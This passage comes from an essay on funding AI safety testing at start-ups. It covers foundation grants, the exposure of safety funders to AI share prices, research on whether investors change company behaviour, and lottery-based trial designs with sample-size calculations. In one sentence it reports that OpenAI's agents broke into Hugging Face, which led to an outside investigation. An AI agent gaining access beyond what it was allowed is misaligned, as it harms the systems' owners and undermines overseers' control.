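| June | More than $130 million | AI resilience, with grants still to be finalised |
| September | More than $125 million | Scientific datasets for health research |
| October | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits |

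The April and June figures come from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced the datasets in *Public Data for Health*, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the nonprofits. About a third of the total in the table is for AI resilience, which Zaremba divides into preventing engineered pandemics, protecting computer systems, making AI models safe and studying AI's effects on young people. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, but the announcement doesn't list the amount for each area.

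Model safety includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Better standards could eventually help the clinic company, but neither Taylor nor Zaremba mentions paying for tests at young companies. A surplus given to "AI resilience" might therefore fund useful work on pandemics but no testing at start-ups.

*$1 billion is not enough* argues that the Foundation's promise is far too small for its wealth. A billion dollars is 0.6% of its $167 billion. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. Whether or not that rule applies to the Foundation, 5% of its holdings would be more than $8 billion. But the Foundation was still hiring its programme heads in March, and selling billions of dollars of shares in an unlisted company takes time. It would probably have wasted much of an $8 billion budget in its first year. The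 criticism will be harder to answer if spending stays near $1 billion a year. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, as Taylor wrote when the recapitalisation closed, and spending that much would take at least 25 years at that pace.

The OpenAI Foundation's choice of people also affects how independent the testing can be. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board, which should help it judge whether a proposed test is any good. But the Foundation's wealth still consists mainly of OpenAI shares, which could lose value after a damaging report on OpenAI's models.

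### When safety money depends on AI share prices

A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cut the Foundation's equity by about $14 billion, fourteen times what it promised to spend in its first year. Other safety funders are similarly exposed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned listings.

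That forecast covers giving of every kind, and AI safety may receive only a small part of it. The listings aren't certain either, and OpenAI's has already been delayed to 2027. A safety group that hires staff because of the $40 billion forecast could end up paying them from its reserves.

Money from Coefficient Giving already pays for checks on the big AI developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million Coefficient grant. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is beginning to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized.

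That dependence has an advantage. AI companies will probably be worth most when their systems are most capable and most widely used, which is also when the most testing is needed. A charity that holds AI shares would then have more to spend. But systems stay in use after share prices fall. In a slump, the clinic company might still serve forty clinics while its investors refuse to invest more and its founders lay off the tester. The nonprofit it asked for help would be short of money because of the same slump.

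Suppose a nonprofit holds $200 million of AI shares and spends 5% of their value, or $10 million, each year. If the shares lose 60% of their value, the same rule allows only $4 million. If the nonprofit had sold $30 million of shares beforehand and kept the cash, it could have kept spending $10 million a year for three years. But it would also have given up any later gain on the shares it sold, which would be $30 million if they doubled.

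Holding the shares also gives the nonprofit the same conflict of interest as a fund that tests its own companies, because a critical report that lowered AI share prices by 1% would cost the nonprofit $2 million. The surplus contract could require the fund to pay in cash, or the recipient to sell any shares within a year. Neither rule helps if AI valuations fall before the surplus is paid. If they collapse in the fund's eighth year, the fund may never reach its cap, and the $2 million it spent at the start will be all the safety money it ever provides.

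## Checking whether the funding changed what the company does

A fund that spends $2 million on testers and audits can truthfully report good safety figures to its limited partners even if the money changed nothing. It might report that all 20 of its companies have a safety policy and that 12 pay for outside tests, compared with perhaps 30% of similar start-ups elsewhere. But nine of the 12 might have paid for tests before they met the fund, and the other three might have started because a hospital required it.

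### Careful companies, new policies and changed decisions

The fund could claim that it chose companies that were already careful, that its companies adopted policies, or that its support changed their decisions. Choosing careful companies can do some good if the money keeps them in business. But a fund that pays for testers is claiming to have changed decisions, and evidence that it chose careful companies or that they adopted policies doesn't show that it did.

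Policies are the easiest of the three to produce. The venture firm Radical Ventures puts a clause in its term sheets asking companies to adopt a policy on the ethical use of AI, according to RFK Human Rights. The clinic company could satisfy such a clause in an afternoon by adapting somebody else's policy. Asking its founders how they use the policy may not help much, since founders who spoke to Winecoff and Watkins often told outsiders one thing and did another in their daily work.

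A changed decision usually leaves records that an outsider can check.

| Sign | Evidence to collect | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A delayed release | The launch date planned before the test, the test result and the actual launch date | The product was running late anyway |
| A dropped customer | The draft contract and the message turning it down | The customer wasn't profitable |
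| A fixed test failure | Results on new test messages before and after the repair | The team adjusted the program to suit the old messages |
| A published audit | The full report, with its date and the product version | The company publishes only good reports |

Some changed decisions are harder to see because they leave nothing in the product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with people who promote ethics inside technology companies. Several of them described a problem that their company solved by leaving AI out of a feature. An assessor would learn of such a decision only if somebody had written down the original plan.

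More delays and dropped customers aren't always better. If the clinic company's program passes its test at the first attempt, the company has no reason to delay the launch. The share of serious faults that the company fixed before release is a better measure than the number of faults testers found, which is misleading because the company that tests most will probably find most.

### What AI start-ups have told researchers

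Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, asked start-ups about their decisions as well as their policies. They contacted 3,790 AI start-ups worldwide between January and March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, and received 225 responses, or about 6%. The companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, although almost half had fewer than eleven.

Of the 160 companies in the main tables, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. In the survey, 37 of these companies said their principles had led them to turn down business, 33 to stop using some of their training data and ten to dismiss an employee. More than half had done at least one of the three. The others had done none, though some may never have faced a conflict between their principles and their business interests.

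Companies that obtained data through a partnership with a technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Companies with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data.

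The survey's wording probably accounts for part of these links. The question about costly steps applied only "if your firm has ethical AI principles", so a company that refused a dubious customer but had no such principles was counted as not having refused one. Anything that makes companies more likely to write principles will therefore seem to make them more likely to act on them. The GDPR result has a further problem, because a company could count as having GDPR experience if it had deleted data to comply with the law.

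The paper's results on funding are inconsistent. According to the abstract, companies with institutional funding beyond the seed stage were more likely to have principles. In the main regressions, they were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them, and having raised money before 2020 made no clear difference. The abstract may refer to a model that adds a term for companies with both kinds of funding. That term is positive, but the model's three coefficients (−0.47, −0.06 and 0.37) still add up to those companies being about 16 or 17 points less likely to have principles than companies with neither. Companies with earlier funding were 12.5 points more likely to have turned down business, but that result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

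Bessen and colleagues don't claim that any of these links is causal. They adjusted for the kinds of company that were less likely to reply, and they compared companies of similar age, size and location. They couldn't adjust for the founders' conscientiousness, which might lead a company to write principles, attract a careful partner and refuse a bad customer. A single survey also can't show which of these came first. None of the costly steps was a safety test or a delayed release, so even if the links were causal, we would learn little about whether the clinic company would hire a tester.

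*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a larger survey, in which 376 of 4,593 start-ups responded and 59% of respondents had ethical principles. Having a policy was unrelated to later funding, but companies that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minorities were more likely to receive further venture money. Because this conduct came before the funding, the result doesn't show that investors made companies more careful. Investors may reward careful companies, or promising companies may find it easier to refuse a customer.

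*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) examines what 414 AI workers in 43 countries know and do about ethics in different jobs. Reframe's survey asked venture investors to rate their own firms. Neither of these more recent surveys compared start-ups before and after an investment.

### What investors have changed elsewhere

Research on venture capital in general gives much better evidence that investors can change companies. Their effect is hard to measure because good investors choose good companies, which would probably do well without help. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend avoided this problem in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* by studying new airline routes.

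Bernstein and colleagues used new airline routes to test whether companies change when their investors can visit more easily. Until 1988, for example, the fastest trip from Boston to Salt Lake City included a stop in Chicago. Delta then introduced a direct flight, which made it easier for a Massachusetts venture firm to visit Anesta, a Salt Lake City drug company it had already backed. Because the firm had chosen Anesta before the route opened, its choice couldn't explain a change afterwards. The researchers compared the change at companies like Anesta with the change over the same period at companies whose investors had no new route, and they allowed for booms in the company's city and the investor's.

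Their data covered 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new airline route shortened the round trip between an investor and a company, by an average of 126 minutes. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. The researchers couldn't observe the visits themselves, but 86% of the 306 venture investors they surveyed agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies.

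The effect came mainly from lead investors, who are usually the most involved in a company. An investor who owns 1% of the clinic company shouldn't expect to gain the same influence by visiting more often.

None of these outcomes measures safety. An investor who visits more often might ask about the Spanish test messages or might press the founders to launch by March, and either could help the company go public. Researchers could use the same airline routes to study safety if they had records of tests and accidents at thousands of start-ups, but there is no public register of start-ups' safety tests as there is for patents.

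*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that after private equity firms bought companies listed on US stock exchanges, workers suffered fewer injuries and the companies committed fewer violations of safety rules. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. The companies whose injury rates fell most were also more likely to return to the stock market, so the new owners seem to have profited from the improvement.

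A venture fund can't be expected to do as much, because it typically owns a minority stake, while a buyout firm controls the whole company and can replace its managers. In a 2018 version of the paper, Cohn and colleagues also reported that injuries fell after buyouts of publicly traded companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for quick results. A start-up is already private, and a fund that wants a launch before the next funding round adds to the pressure.

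### Impact investors and responsible-investment pledges

Impact investors are a closer comparison for a fund that cares about safety, because they have social aims. *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2025) used confidential US census records to follow companies that these investors backed. It matched each company with up to five that had ordinary venture funding and up to five that had neither kind of investor.

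After the investment, the impact-backed companies hired more women, more minority workers and more people with less education. Their pay rises also favoured minorities and ordinary employees more. Total employment and payroll grew more slowly than at the companies with ordinary venture funding, but faster than at those with no such investor.

Lerner and colleagues don't claim that the investors caused any of this, because they may have picked companies that already planned to hire such workers. They argue that the results are still evidence against "impact washing", or making unfounded social claims. That seems right, since these investors did put money into companies that behaved differently. But a limited partner who paid extra to change companies' behaviour would want to know how much of the difference the founders had already planned. Counting new employees is also much easier than judging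 whether an AI company's tests are any good.

Pledges have a weaker record. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, found that mutual funds attracted a lot more money after signing the Principles for Responsible Investment, a set of United Nations-backed commitments on ESG issues. On average, the funds' ESG scores didn't improve. Kim and Yoon found no sign that the funds had moved money towards companies with better scores, or that the companies they held had improved. A safety pledge for venture funds could easily fail in the same way if signing it helps with fundraising and nobody checks what the funds do afterwards.

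Even a very large group of investors may do little to change what companies do. Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses big polluters to cut emissions, grew from 225 investors in 2017 to more than 700 in 2023. By then its members together owned an average of 19.5% of the companies they had targeted. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compared those companies with other large emitters and found no significant effect on their climate disclosures or on the carbon they emitted per unit of output. The coalition did seem to make companies set more medium- and long-term targets, but not more short-term ones.

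The coalition chose its first 100 companies mechanically, by size of emissions, then added 61 more at its own discretion, without publishing a clear rule. That one positive result, on target-setting, came mainly from the 61, which may already have been planning to set targets. A venture fund could produce the same pattern by offering its testers to the keenest founders and then reporting that those founders ran more tests. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, but that connection is unlikely to have encouraged a largely negative finding.

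Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, got a clearer result from a randomised experiment with a company that compiles stock market indices. The index company wanted to ask firms to commit to a climate target that an independent body, the Science Based Targets initiative, would check. It could handle only 300 of the 1,227 firms, so the researchers chose the 300 by lottery. The index company's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen firm, explaining that firms without such a target would lose their place in its climate indices.

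A year later, 21.0% of the firms that received the letter had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the others, or about 16 extra firms for 300 letters. The updated abstract of Kölbel and Heeb's *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (2024) gives a gap of 6.4 percentage points within two years. It also reports that the letter led firms to cut their reported emissions by about 18% after four years, so in this case the commitments were followed by a change in what firms reported doing.

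Heeb and Kölbel warn that other campaigns may not get the same result. Their letter made one specific request that firms could meet at a reasonable cost, and it carried a credible threat. The clinic company's testing covenant has the same features. But the firms in the experiment were large listed companies, and a founder with three months of cash may respond very differently.

### A fair test of safety support

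If a fund's three testing specialists can't help every company this year, the fund can use a lottery in the same way. It should first help any company whose product might soon kill someone. It can then pair the remaining companies by size and type of product, and draw lots within each pair. Founders may accept a lottery more readily than a partner's choice, since the partner can't use it to favour their best investment.

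If refusing help to half the companies seems unacceptable, the fund can help everyone in stages. The lottery decides which companies get help this year and which next year, and the fund compares the two groups just before the second group starts. Companies in the second group may put off tests they would otherwise have bought, which would make the support look more effective than it is. The comparison also ends after a year, so the fund can't use it to learn whether the support prevents rare accidents later.

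The fund should publish its measures before the draw, as Heeb and Kölbel did. For a shared specialist or a mentor, the main measure could be:

> Within 12 months of the lottery, did someone independent of both the company and the fund test the product customers use and give the company a written report?

That question wouldn't suit a voucher for outside tests, because the answers would mostly show how many companies had used the voucher. It also wouldn't suit a covenant that already requires the test. In those cases the fund could measure whether the company fixed the serious faults the test found before release, or whether it paid for another test after the fund's money ran out.

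The published plan also has to cover companies that close or change their product during the year. The final comparison should include every company in the lottery, even those that were offered help and ignored it. If the fund counted only the companies that accepted, it would be comparing keen founders with everyone else, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

Outside assessors should then examine both groups without knowing which companies received help. They would ask every company for the same records, and someone else would remove any mention of the fund's specialists before the assessors read them. At the invented rate of $2,500 a day used earlier, two days at each of 180 companies would cost $900,000. That is expensive, but offering a $45,000 voucher to half of those companies would cost up to $4.05 million, and without the assessments nobody would know whether to offer it again.

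### How many companies the test needs

Suppose 30% of companies would get an outside test without support, and the fund hopes to raise that to 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those two thresholds supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the companies needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

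The trial therefore needs about 180 companies in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Share with outside tests, without and with support | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 50% | About 90 |
| 30% and 60% | About 40 |
| 30% and 70% | About 20 |

If the support would raise testing by 20 percentage points among companies that use it, but half the companies offered it ignore the offer, testing would rise by only 10 points across the whole group. The trial would then need about 350 companies in each group. Persuading founders to accept the help may improve the trial more than recruiting another fund.

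Effects on accidents are harder to study than effects on testing. In the clinic example, safety work cut the chance of a serious failure over two years from 10% to 2%. Detecting a fall that large would take about 135 companies in each group, followed for two years. If the work cut the chance only to 8%, detecting the change would take about 3,200 in each group. A trial of safety support will therefore usually have to measure what companies do and rely on other evidence that those practices prevent harm.

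Few funds hold close to 180 companies. The example fund has 20, and the investors who answered Bernstein and colleagues' survey had an average portfolio of 6.58. With ten companies in each group, a trial would have only about a 5% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% with the usual statistical test. About one time in four, the supported group would do no better than the other group even though the support worked, so a fund that ran this trial alone could easily cancel a useful programme.

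### Pooling funds, and what one fund can learn

Nine funds could run the trial together if each had 20 eligible companies. If each had only 13, it would take 14 funds. The funds would all have to offer the same support, use the same measures and hire the same assessors. A foundation could hold the records, since rival funds may not want to show each other their companies' test results.

Each fund should hold its own lottery, so that the trial compares companies with the same investor. Supporting every company in some funds and none in others would require a larger trial, because companies in the same fund tend to resemble each other and each extra one adds less information. If differences between funds account for 5% of the variation in testing, a trial of that kind with 20 companies per fund needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many companies, which is about 176 in each group and 18 funds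 altogether. The drawback of a lottery within each fund is that founders may share what they learn. If the clinic company passes its test plan to a company that lost the draw, the support will look less effective than it was.

The funds can build their portfolios over time. If each of the nine makes five investments a year, they will reach 180 companies in four years and have results in five. AI products and the best ways to test them will have changed a lot by then, so the measures should describe who did the testing and what the company did about the results, without naming a particular test.

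A single fund can still learn whether founders accept its help, how long a test takes, what it costs and which faults it finds. It could also detect a very large effect. If eight of ten supported companies got an outside test and only one of ten unsupported companies did, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The fund should be much more cautious about an absence of accidents, because even if each of ten companies had a 26% chance of a serious failure, all ten would avoid one about 5% of the time.

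A single fund can also trace individual decisions if it starts keeping records before the test. Suppose the clinic company's founders write down in February that they will launch on March 1. The tester then finds that the program treats nine of 100 emergency messages in Spanish as routine. The founders postpone the launch to April 12, fix the program and pass a test on new messages. The dated plan makes it hard to argue that they would have waited anyway, and the fund can check that the fix came after the tester's report. The fund should keep the same record for every company it helps, including those that launched on schedule despite the report.
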